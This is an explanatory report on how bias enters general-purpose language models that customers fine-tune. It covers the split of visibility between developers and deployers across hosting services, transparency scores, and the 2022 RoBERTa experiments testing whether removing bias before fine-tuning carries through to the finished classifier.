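# Reducing bias in AI models that customers fine-tune: what developers and deployers can each change and see

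## How a model passes from developer to deployer, and where bias can enter

Bias in an AI model is a systematic difference in how the model portrays or treats people of different groups, such as women and men, or speakers of different dialects. This report covers general-purpose language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can summarise a document, answer a customer or sort job applications. Most organisations that use such a model did not build it. A *developer*, such as OpenAI or Meta, trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. A *deployer*, such as a bank or an employer, adapts the model and uses it on real people. Sometimes a *vendor* sells the deployer a finished product, such as hiring software, that runs on a developer's model.

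*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers broadly agree fairness depends on context. A general-purpose model has no single context, and its developer trains it without knowing whether it will write recipes or screen tenants. The deployer knows, but receives the model after the most expensive part of the training is over.

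### From pre-training to use

A developer begins with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the network large collections of text and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next word better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer chooses the data, and usually filters them to remove duplicates and harmful material. It also chooses the *training objective*, the quantity that training is designed to improve. Here that quantity is the accuracy of the predictions, which improves whether the network learns a rule of grammar or a habit of calling nurses "she".

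The result is a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model is generally not yet fit for practical use. *Post-training* makes the model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method in three steps. First, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, people rank them, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference version.

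The developer still chooses everything at this stage, but now trains the model to satisfy a set of raters instead of to predict text, which gives bias another way in. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this prioritises the raters' own norms of professionalism, risk and proper behaviour, and those norms can later affect who gets a job or a loan. Some developers use another AI model instead of human raters, which is cheaper at scale but can pass on that model's biases.

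The deployer then *fine-tunes* the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of its own. It chooses the examples and therefore which answers count as correct. If the deployer downloads a model with *open weights*, parameters that anyone can copy and run, it does the training on its own machines. In *hosted fine-tuning*, the training runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, which decides what kinds of training to offer. Even then, the developer often sees little of the deployer's data.

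Many deployers skip fine-tuning and only write a *prompt*, a set of standing instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples, that the model reads with each request. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but its wording can still matter a good deal. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States, presenting the same facts in different formats. The format changed both the accuracy of the decisions and the gap between men and women. Adding worked examples raised accuracy scores by 4.9 to 59.6 per cent, but the effect on fairness varied considerably between datasets.

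In the last stage, the deployer puts the model to use and decides how high a score an applicant needs, whether a person reviews the result, and what happens to someone the system turns down. Even a sound model can do damage at this stage if people use it for the wrong job. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) calls this deployment bias. Its example is a tool that predicts whether a person will commit another crime, which courts have also used to help decide how long sentences should be.

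### A bank that trains on its own decisions

Suppose a bank wants a model to make a first decision on loan applications. It has ten years of files, each with the applicant's age, sex, income and request, and the loan officer's decision. The bank turns each applicant's details into text, such as a sentence that begins "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". One of the formats that Azime and colleagues tested uses this style. The bank then pairs each text with the officer's decision, "approve" or "deny", which serves as the *label*, the answer the model must learn to give. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to give the officers' answers as often as possible.

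This procedure never checks whether the officers were right. Suppose they approved 80 of every 100 men who would have repaid a loan, but only 60 of every 100 such women. A model that had no notion of gender when the bank received it would still learn to turn down more of these women, because training rewards it for matching the labels. The developer did not choose those labels, may never see them, and could not have changed them by removing every stereotype from the original model.

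*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applicants and trained it on admission files from earlier years. The people who made the earlier admission decisions were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program repeated the pattern. The British Medical Journal wrote that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

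Deleting the applicant's sex from the bank's files would do little to reduce the bias, because many other details differ slightly between men and women and together can reveal it. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that a model trained on enough such details will use them in place of the missing one and make essentially the same decisions. Collecting twenty years of the same officers' decisions instead of ten would not help either, because the labels would still be skewed. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer who adds many more women to the data for a program that rates job candidates. Nothing changes, because the human ratings he uses as labels are skewed.

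Changing the label does make a difference, though not always the expected one. The bank could train the model to predict repayment instead of the officer's decision. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, worked out what follows when past decisions were biased. Applied to the bank, their model has an officer approve a man if

E[Y | X, U] ≥ c

and a woman only if

E[Y | X, U] ≥ c + τ.

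The left-hand side is the applicant's expected chance of repaying (Y), given what the file records (X) and what only the officer knows (U), such as an impression from an interview. The ordinary bar is c, and τ is the extra margin that a biased officer demands of women. The outcome depends on what the bank then asks the model to predict:

- If the model predicts the officer's decision for all applicants, it inherits the bias. The larger τ is, the worse women do.
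- If it predicts repayment, using only the people who got loans, the bias reverses. The larger τ is, the better women do.
- If the bank fills the gaps by counting every rejected applicant as someone who did not repay, the model inherits the bias again.

An example shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose loan officers approve men whose chance of repaying they estimate at 70 per cent or more, but require at least 80 per cent for women. Among approved applicants with identical files, the women will be safer borrowers, for reasons the files do not record. A model trained on these borrowers' repayments will treat women in general as safer.

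Rambachan and Roth prove these results under fairly strict conditions. Officers must have private information, and the records must measure repayment without bias. The simulation that supports the theory uses police searches in New York, not loans. A real bank may well fail the second condition. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if men borrow on easier terms, their repayment record makes them look more creditworthy than they are. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, either, and lenders can only estimate those outcomes, using methods called "reject inference". People who have never had credit do not appear in credit files at all. In the United States, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), Black and Hispanic people are more likely than white or Asian people to have no credit file or one too thin to score.

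Even with these complications, the bank's choice of label is probably the most powerful control anyone has over this model's treatment of women.

### Intrinsic bias and downstream bias

*Intrinsic bias* means stereotyped associations in the model itself, before anyone applies it to a task. One early test measures how close words such as "he" and "she" are to the names of occupations in the numerical space where a model represents words. Another compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. *Downstream bias*, which many papers call extrinsic bias, means differences between groups in errors or outcomes when the model performs a particular task. For example, the bank's model has intrinsic bias if it associates "engineer" with men, and downstream bias if it rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, whether or not it makes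 that association.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) traces how the meaning of "intrinsic" has widened. The term first covered only a model's internal numbers, then also its next-word probabilities, and some researchers now use it for anything measured before fine-tuning. This last sense best fits the handover from developer to deployer, because it separates what a developer can test before release from what shows up only in use.

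The *bias transfer hypothesis* is the claim that bias from pre-training carries over into a model's behaviour on tasks after adaptation. This claim needs evidence, and there is some reason to doubt it even without fine-tuning. Lum and colleagues ran short, artificial tests of gender stereotypes on seven models, then had the same models write bedtime stories, character sketches and English exercises. The least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance.

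### Counting errors by group

Measuring downstream bias means comparing error rates between groups. The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified people whom the system selects. If it selects 80 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women, the rates are 0.80 and 0.60, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that qualified men and women had the same chance of being selected, which computer scientists call *equality of opportunity*.

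The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified people whom the system selects anyway. If it also approves 20 of 100 unqualified men and 10 of 100 unqualified women, the rates are 0.20 and 0.10. The men therefore benefit in two ways, because the system rejects fewer qualified men than qualified women and approves more unqualified men than unqualified women. A third measure compares overall approval rates, regardless of qualification. Here the system approves 100 of 200 men (50 per cent) and 70 of 200 women (35 per cent).

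All but the last of these figures depend on knowing who was qualified, and the bank can easily get this wrong. Suppose its model copies the loan officers' decisions perfectly. If the bank treats those decisions as the truth, the model has approved every "qualified" man and woman. Both true positive rates are 1.0, their ratio is 1, and the model looks flawless. The gap of 80 to 60 appears only when the bank compares the decisions with applicants' actual creditworthiness, which it never observed for those it rejected.

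### Harm through portrayal and harm through lost opportunities

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. *Representational harm* occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. *Allocational harm* occurs when a group loses out on resources or opportunities; *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) gives loans and jobs as examples. One system can cause both. Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that showed ads about criminal records more often when people searched for African American names. Stereotyping people this way is a representational harm, and if a lender saw the ads and refused someone a loan because of them, that would also be an allocational harm.

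A developer can often find a demeaning portrayal by reading what its model writes, but a pattern of refused loans shows up in the bank's records, across thousands of decisions that may each look reasonable. Raman and colleagues note that much of the research on generative AI studies how models represent groups, and that this work may not capture what happens once an organisation builds a model into its decisions.

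### What each side can change and see

| | Can change | Can see | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Pre-training data and objective; post-training examples, raters and reward model; the fine-tuning methods it offers | Its own training data; intrinsic bias; results of its own tests | Customers' fine-tuning data and labels; the decisions customers make; the people affected |
| **Deployer** | Choice of model; fine-tuning examples and labels; prompt; cut-off score; human review | Its own records and applicants; its decisions and their recorded outcomes, and so much of the downstream bias | How the developer trained and tested the model; what would have happened to people it rejected |

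What developers and deployers can each change and see depends on how the model is supplied. A deployer that downloads open weights can test for intrinsic bias itself, but the developer may be unable to see what happens to the model afterwards. When a vendor sits between them, the deployer may be able to change and see less. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) considers a company that buys a complete system and trains it further on its own data. The company's changes might explain some of the system's behaviour, but to judge the risks it will probably still need to know what data the developer used and how it tested the model. Public information on both is limited for most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

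When a fine-tuned model discriminates, the cause may be the original model, the deployer's changes or the way people used it, and the developer and deployer can each blame the other. Anyone examining a case should ask whether the organisation that could have prevented the harm could also have seen it and, if not, what the other organisation would have had to tell it.

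## What a developer can see when a customer fine-tunes its model

The bank with the biased loan officers can fine-tune its model on its own machines, the developer's, or those of a cloud company that rents out other firms' models. This choice affects whether the developer could notice that the officers had turned down too many creditworthy women.

### Three places to fine-tune

With open weights, the bank keeps the training file, the tuned model and every application it later decides. The developer may not even know that the bank uses its model unless the bank tells it.

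OpenAI controls much more of the process when a customer fine-tunes through its own service. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, the bank writes its examples into a text file, one per line, each with a request and the correct answer. Ten lines are enough to start. The bank uploads the file, and OpenAI trains a copy of the model on its servers. The bank gets back an identifier to include in later requests, but never receives the model's parameters.

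OpenAI keeps the uploaded file and the record of the training job until the customer deletes them. By default, it also logs prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of those logs, but this doesn't cover training files or fine-tuning jobs. If the bank had zero data retention, OpenAI could still hold the ten years of past decisions used for training, but it would have no log of the new decisions.

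OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, it has accepted no jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs. Tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027. A bank that wants to keep fine-tuning will have to take its training file to another service, quite possibly one where the developer sees nothing.

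Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software for running and training the model into a separate account. AWS has one such account for each developer in each region. AWS staff run these accounts and developers cannot enter them, so developers see no logs, prompts or outputs.

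When the bank fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS makes and stores a private copy of the model for the bank. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* promises that the company will keep none of the training data once the job is finished and will pass none to third parties. Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the British environment department, says AWS does not store prompts and outputs either, though the bank can choose to log them for itself.

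| Who holds it | Open weights | OpenAI's service | Another firm's model on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training file** | Deployer | Deployer, and OpenAI until the deployer deletes it | Deployer, and AWS during the job |
| **Tuned model** | Deployer | OpenAI | AWS |
| **Prompts and outputs** | Deployer | Deployer, and OpenAI normally for up to 30 days | Deployer; AWS processes them but does not store them |
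| **Records of real outcomes** | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Only the bank learns which borrowers repaid, and it can take years to find out. OpenAI keeps its logs for a month by default, so even with full permission to study the bank's decisions, it would normally have deleted the records before anyone knew which decisions were mistakes.

### Access without permission

OpenAI can technically open the bank's file, but its terms limit how it may use the file. Since March 2023, it has not trained its models on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, also records OpenAI's promise not to share a customer's fine-tuned model with other customers.

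The exceptions mostly concern abuse. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a likely breach of its policies, and have people read it. A file of politely worded loan decisions is unlikely to trigger either step, even if the decisions are biased.

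On Bedrock, the developer lacks access as well as permission. AWS runs the machines, but it states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that its abuse detection is automatic and that no person has access to the content. Amazon also offers its own models on Bedrock, and for those the host and the developer are the same company. The bank is then protected by AWS's promise, in *Amazon Model Training & Privacy*, not to train the original model on customers' fine-tuning data.

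Privacy law restricts the host further. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf may generally do so only on the customer's instructions, so a host could not decide on its own to study how the bank treats applicants of different origins. The regulation also gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion and health, which are among the most useful details for checking bias.

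### Why a polite file passes

A host can still use software to check a file without anyone reading it. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning on its Azure cloud, said in March 2025 that it screens the training data before the job begins. If the software finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories, such as self-harm or violence. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can use it.

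OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, threatening harassment, sexual content and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test examples fail. None of the categories covers unequal decisions. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their intended use. It has scheduled its own evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and now points customers to another product, Promptfoo.

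In the bank's file, such a check might find a line describing a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan, followed by the answer "deny". The line contains no insult or threat, and the denial may well have been correct. A perfectly fair bank would have thousands of lines like it. The screening software counts bad examples, but no single example here is bad. The problem is that women who would have repaid got "deny" more often than men who would have repaid, and nobody can find that by judging one line at a time.

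Better classifiers of the same kind wouldn't help. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports how well the company's moderation model detects undesired content in several public collections, including posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and a set of toxic comments. A model with a perfect score on these would still flag nothing in the bank's file. Microsoft has a category called "hate_fairness", but it rates the severity of harmful text and doesn't compare how a lender treats two groups.

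### Group labels and outcomes

A different program could do the comparison. If the file states each applicant's sex, it takes very little code to count approvals. Suppose the count shows that officers approved 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. At least two different histories could have produced this file:

- Exactly 100 of the men and 70 of the women would have repaid, and the officers picked out every one of them. Everyone who deserved a loan got one.
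- 100 of the men and 100 of the women would have repaid. The officers approved all 100 of these men but only 70 of these women, so 30 creditworthy women went without.

The two histories could produce identical files. No one can tell the histories apart without knowing who would have repaid, which the files do not record.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, express the two kinds of comparison as conditions of statistical independence. Write f(X) for the decision, A for the applicant's group and Y for the true outcome. Equal approval rates, or *statistical parity*, means

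f(X) ⊥ A,

where ⊥ stands for "is independent of": knowing someone's group tells you nothing about the decision. *Equalised odds*, which requires equal error rates, means

f(X) ⊥ A | Y.

Under the second condition, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help you predict the decision once you know whether they would have repaid. Checking the first condition requires each applicant's group label, and checking the second also requires the outcome.

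The bank has no outcome data for the applicants it turned down, and it may lack group labels too. Outside mortgage lending, US federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex, so a US bank might have to estimate these labels from names and addresses.

OpenAI could run a useful test without labels or outcomes by sending the tuned model pairs of invented applications, identical except that one says "male" and the other "female", and counting how often the answer changes. It already tests every tuned model before release, so this would not be a large technical step. It would need to learn, from the bank or the bank's file, that the model decides on loans and what format the applications take. The test would miss bias that works through other details, such as career breaks, but it would catch some bias that the present 13 categories don't.

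### The case for keeping the file closed

Developers have good reasons for not reading their customers' files. The applicants gave their details to a bank, and most would be surprised to find that an AI company had them. The bank has its own reason to keep the files private, since ten years of decisions are a fairly complete record of its lending policy, and the developer may also sell to the bank's competitors. Each additional reader also adds to the risk of a leak. AWS warns that a tuned model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers, so the model needs protection as well as the files.

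A developer that insisted on inspecting customers' fine-tuning files would probably also drive its more cautious customers to open-weight models. It then couldn't screen those customers' files at all, even for hate speech or violence.

The gain would be modest in any case, because a developer could not tell from the file alone which of the two histories above had produced it. The developer would learn more from a few figures, such as approval and default rates by group, which the bank could calculate and supply without sharing any applications. Proposals for compulsory disclosure could include such figures. Confidentiality terms also do not always determine who must produce customers' data, since a court can rule on that, as one did in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software.

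### What deployers are not told

The bank also knows little about how the developer made the model. The most systematic evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 items of information, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports and received seven, then searched public documents for six more companies that had not supplied one.

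Of the 100 items, 34 cover how the model is made, including the languages and subjects in the training data, the instructions given to people who write training examples, and the objective of each stage of training. Developers scored an average of 9.2 out of 34, with a median of 6. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3, and Mistral and Midjourney each scored 0. IBM scored all 34, so a company can evidently disclose this much if it wants to.

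If the bank doesn't know what data the model was trained on, it can only guess whether that data contained much text by or about the people who apply to it for loans. It also can't tell what sort of answer the developer rewarded without knowing the objectives and instructions. The bank can test the model's behaviour, but only in situations that someone thought of.

Overall scores fell from an average of 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This drop probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues replaced or altered all but 9 of their 100 indicators and made some of them stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to build its model in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The index also leaves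 out anything a developer tells a customer privately under contract, so a large bank may know more than these scores imply, though a small lender probably doesn't.

A developer can release a model's weights and still disclose little else about it. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers that released their weights scored higher on average than the other eight, but DeepSeek scored only 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A bank can test downloaded weights indefinitely without recovering the text the model was trained on.

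The developers that sell mainly to businesses do better. On average, the four in the index scored around five times as many points on how their models are made as the other nine. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all focus on business customers, although one company that declined to take part had told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for such firms. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions, but an average of only four companies, one of them IBM, is weak evidence about the sector.

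### How hidden choices limit the deployer

A developer's choices can restrict the bank even if the bank never learns of them. Hopkins and colleagues represent a fine-tuned model as

f(x) = r₁φ₁(x) + r₂φ₂(x) + … + r_Nφ_N(x).

Each φ is a feature that the developer's model extracts from an application, and each r is the weight that the deployer's fine-tuning gives it. The deployer can choose any weights, but only for features the developer has provided. Hopkins and colleagues prove, in this simplified setting, that if the developer trained the model to meet a fairness standard, the deployer can undo that work, but doing so makes the deployer's results less accurate or less fair by its own standard.

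They then trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the photographs, water birds usually appear against water, and the background stood in for a protected characteristic such as sex. Both the original training and the fine-tuning minimised

prediction error + α × unfairness,

with α set separately for each stage, from 0 to 25.6. A larger α means that training gives more weight to fairness. The higher the developer's α, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that the deployer could reach afterwards. The developer's choice of fairness measure also had more influence on these combinations than the deployer's.

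Bird data is very different from lending data, and the theory keeps the features fixed, whereas fine-tuning often changes them, so the size of the effect in a language model could be quite different. Hopkins and colleagues do not argue against fairness work by developers, since leaving it out also has consequences. But the result suggests how a bank could face a persistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness and wrongly blame its own data, because nobody had told it what the developer had trained the model for.

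### Several models in a row

Many products combine models from different firms. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hiring tool in which one program reads a scanned résumé, another extracts the relevant text, a third predicts the candidate's quality, and the employer's tool makes a recommendation. If the employer has to explain a rejection, it can examine only its own part and must rely on its suppliers' explanations for the rest.

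Each explanation is approximate, and the errors can compound. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected error after a chain of d models is at most

Cᵈ⁻¹ × (error in the first explanation) + (errors added on the way),

where C is a constant that depends on the models. If C were 2, four models in a row could multiply the first error by 8. In simulations with small networks and artificial data, the explanations did get worse as the chain grew longer. They were also more demanding. To reverse a decision, a rejected person would have had to change more by following the combined explanation than by following one drawn from the whole system at once. An employer could avoid much of this by testing its suppliers' models directly, but that can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each explanation.

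Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors should study how the parts of an AI system affect one another. They imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report, even though the employee had only had a bad afternoon. Testing the open-weight model alone would not reveal what went wrong. Access to its parameters wouldn't either, because the other parts may remain closed.

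The paper is a conceptual argument, and the chatbot is an invented case. An auditor who only wants to know whether a bank rejects too many creditworthy women can measure the bank's final decisions. The chain matters when someone has to find the cause and decide who should fix it, but each firm can usually see only the part it manages.

### Whose job is it?

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners, from data labellers and academic researchers to people who build finished products, about which ethical issues they felt able and responsible to address. Many did not see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as theirs to answer.

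In *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, his summary of the work, Widder (2023) connects this attitude with *modularity*, the practice of building software from parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but someone who reuses a model may not know whether its training data were biased, and someone who builds one may not know what bias would mean in its eventual use. Widder argues that this lack of knowledge makes it harder for people to feel responsible. The pressure to grow quickly adds to the problem, as does the low status of ethics work compared with the "real work" of building systems.

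Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common these attitudes are, and Widder and Nafus conducted them before the recent spread of generative AI. What people said about their responsibilities may also differ from what they do. But the interviews suggest that better access to data alone would not be enough. An engineer at OpenAI who could lawfully open the bank's file might still consider fair lending the bank's responsibility, while the bank's staff might assume that OpenAI had already dealt with bias.

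Some interviewees found ways to influence what happened elsewhere in the chain, through friendships with colleagues, marketing, and their employers' wish to please customers. The last of these is the most useful to a deployer. For example, if a bank makes its purchase depend on answers about training data, the developer's staff have a commercial reason to find those answers.

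## The 2022 RoBERTa experiments: does removing bias before fine-tuning help afterwards?

Suppose the developer tells the bank that it has removed gender stereotypes from its model. Whether this makes the bank's lending fairer depends on what fine-tuning does to stereotypes. If they persist through fine-tuning, the developer can fix the problem once for every customer. If the bank's data overwrite them, the bank will have to look there for the cause of any unfairness.

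Researchers tested this several years ago on models that are very small by today's standards. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis and described two versions. In the strong version, stereotypes from pre-training carry over into the fine-tuned model and cause harm in its task. In the weaker version, the pre-trained model is at least the main influence on that harm. If either version is true, removing stereotypes before fine-tuning should make the finished system noticeably fairer.

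The experiments used the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. RoBERTa learned in pre-training to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, and it does not hold conversations. To fine-tune it, the researchers added a layer that outputs a category, then trained the model on labelled examples. They did the work of both developer and deployer, and because each run took only four to six hours on one graphics processor, they could try about 60 variations.

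### Two tasks, each with two measures of bias

One task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset contains more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, and each refers to its subject as either "he" or "she". The researchers used a version without the pronouns, though other clues to gender, such as "mother", remained. If a recruiter used such a classifier to find surgeons, a surgeon it misclassified might never be contacted.

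They measured downstream bias with the ratio of true positive rates from the bank example, calculated separately for each occupation y:

TPR(y, g) = P[Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y]

TPB(y) = TPR(y, she/her) ÷ TPR(y, he/him)

Y is the person's real occupation, Ŷ is the prediction and G is the set of pronouns. A ratio below 1 means the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men.

For intrinsic bias they used a *pronoun-ranking* test on the model before fine-tuning. It compares the probabilities of short sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse":

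PRB(y) = log[p(y, she) ÷ π(y, she)] − log[p(y, he) ÷ π(y, he)]

Here p is the pronoun's probability with the occupation filled in, and π is its probability with the occupation hidden. Including π corrects for any general preference the model has for one pronoun. Suppose the model gives "she" 0.3 and "he" 0.6 when the occupation is hidden, but "she" 0.6 and "he" 0.3 when it is "nurse". Filling in "nurse" doubles the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", so the score is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. A score of 0 would mean that filling in "nurse" doesn't shift the model towards either pronoun.

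The other task was to detect toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human annotators had marked each comment as toxic or not. The researchers looked at 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim". To measure downstream bias for a term, they took the share of harmless comments mentioning it that the classifier wrongly flagged, and divided that by the share wrongly flagged among all harmless comments. A value of 2 means that harmless comments containing the term are twice as likely to be flagged as harmless comments in general. (The equation printed in the paper describes toxic comments that the classifier misses, which contradicts the paper's text.) To measure intrinsic bias, the researchers had RoBERTa complete short sentences about, for example, a Muslim friend, and used another model to score how negative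 the 20 most likely words were.

### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues made four kinds of change, three to the model and one to the fine-tuning data:

- They skipped pre-training and fine-tuned a network whose parameters were random.
- They added random noise to the numbers with which RoBERTa represents words.
- They applied SentDebias, a published method for removing gender from a model's representations.
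- They altered the fine-tuning data. For the biographies, they evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" within each occupation. For the comments, they removed those that mentioned the identity terms.

SentDebias takes sentences that differ only in gendered words and finds the directions, v₁ to v_k, along which the model's representations of them differ most. It then subtracts the part of each representation h that lies along those directions:

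ĥ = h − γ(⟨h, v₁⟩v₁ + … + ⟨h, v_k⟩v_k)

The standard method sets γ to 1, which leaves nothing along the gender directions. The researchers tried values from −50 to 50.

The table compares the pattern of downstream bias after each change with the pattern in an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Change | Biographies | Comments |
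|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | – |
| Equal numbers of "he" and "she" | 0.94 | – |
| No comments with identity terms | – | 0.93 |
| No comments with identity terms and no pre-training | – | 0.09 |

The most striking figure is the 0.93 for biographies. A network trained only on the biographies made much the same errors about women as one pre-trained on a large part of the web, though it was somewhat less accurate overall, at 80.4 per cent against 86.3.

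SentDebias reduced bias on the pronoun-ranking test, as intended. But however strongly the researchers applied it, the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The recognition rate for "she" biographies was therefore about 0.77 of the rate for "he" biographies, close to the 0.75 ratio in the bank example. A developer who ran only the pronoun test would have reported a success. To see that nothing had changed for surgeons, they would have needed the fine-tuned classifier and a set of labelled biographies.

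A correlation shows that the same occupations stayed worst off, but it could stay high even if every gap had halved. For the biographies, the gaps also stayed roughly the same size. For the comments, skipping pre-training or adding noise modestly reduced the bias against the typical term, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", didn't shrink and sometimes grew.

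### What the fine-tuning data explained

Before any of these changes, intrinsic and downstream bias were correlated, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. But stereotypes in the model may not have caused the downstream errors. The pre-training text and the biographies come from the same society, and nurses are mostly women in both, so the biographies alone could produce errors that match the model's stereotypes.

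Steed and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others fixed:

log TPB = β₀ + β₁ × PRB + β₂ × S + f + c

S is the share of biographies in an occupation that use "she", and f and c adjust for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. If the pre-trained model were the main influence, β₁ would be large and β₂ small.

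They found the reverse. Across all the pre-trained versions, β₂ was 0.633, so raising the share of "she" biographies by ten percentage points increases the ratio of true positive rates by about 6.5 per cent (e^0.0633). Reducing the pronoun-ranking score by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent.

In the unmodified model, the pronoun-ranking scores alone explained 3 per cent of the variation in the ratio. Adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50 per cent and changed the estimated effect of the stereotypes from slightly positive to slightly negative. One would expect this if the original correlation came from the fine-tuning data. However, the regression's 140 observations are 28 occupations, each counted with five test sentences, so they provide less evidence than 140 independent observations would.

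The comments fit this account less well. The data again had the larger effect, as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic went with a 6.3 per cent rise in the false positive measure, compared with 3.7 per cent for a typical difference in negative sentiment. But in the unmodified model, the estimated effect of the stereotypes barely changed when the regression took the data into account (0.57 before, 0.59 after). The fine-tuning data explained more of the variation but did not account for the link between the model's stereotypes and its errors, so pre-training probably contributed to the bias in this task.

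### Rebalancing the data barely helped

Steed and colleagues removed biographies until "he" and "she" were equally common in every occupation. The pattern of errors stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94, even though the share of women in each occupation explains much of that pattern. They argue that this share is only a rough indicator of the bias in the data. Removing biographies changes the share, but not the words the remaining biographies use to describe women and men.

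Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term did no better. The pre-trained model still showed much the same biases, and it classified the word "gay" as toxic with no other text around it. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult, so the bias didn't depend on the word appearing again in fine-tuning.

The bias disappeared when a network had no pre-training and was trained only on comments without identity terms. But even a few comments containing a term like "gay" brought it back.

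In the comment task, either pre-training or the fine-tuning data could produce the bias on its own. A developer who cleaned the model could therefore see almost no improvement if the customer left its data alone, because the model would relearn the bias from that data. A customer who deleted the offending comments could also see almost no improvement if it used an ordinary model, which would still have the bias from pre-training.

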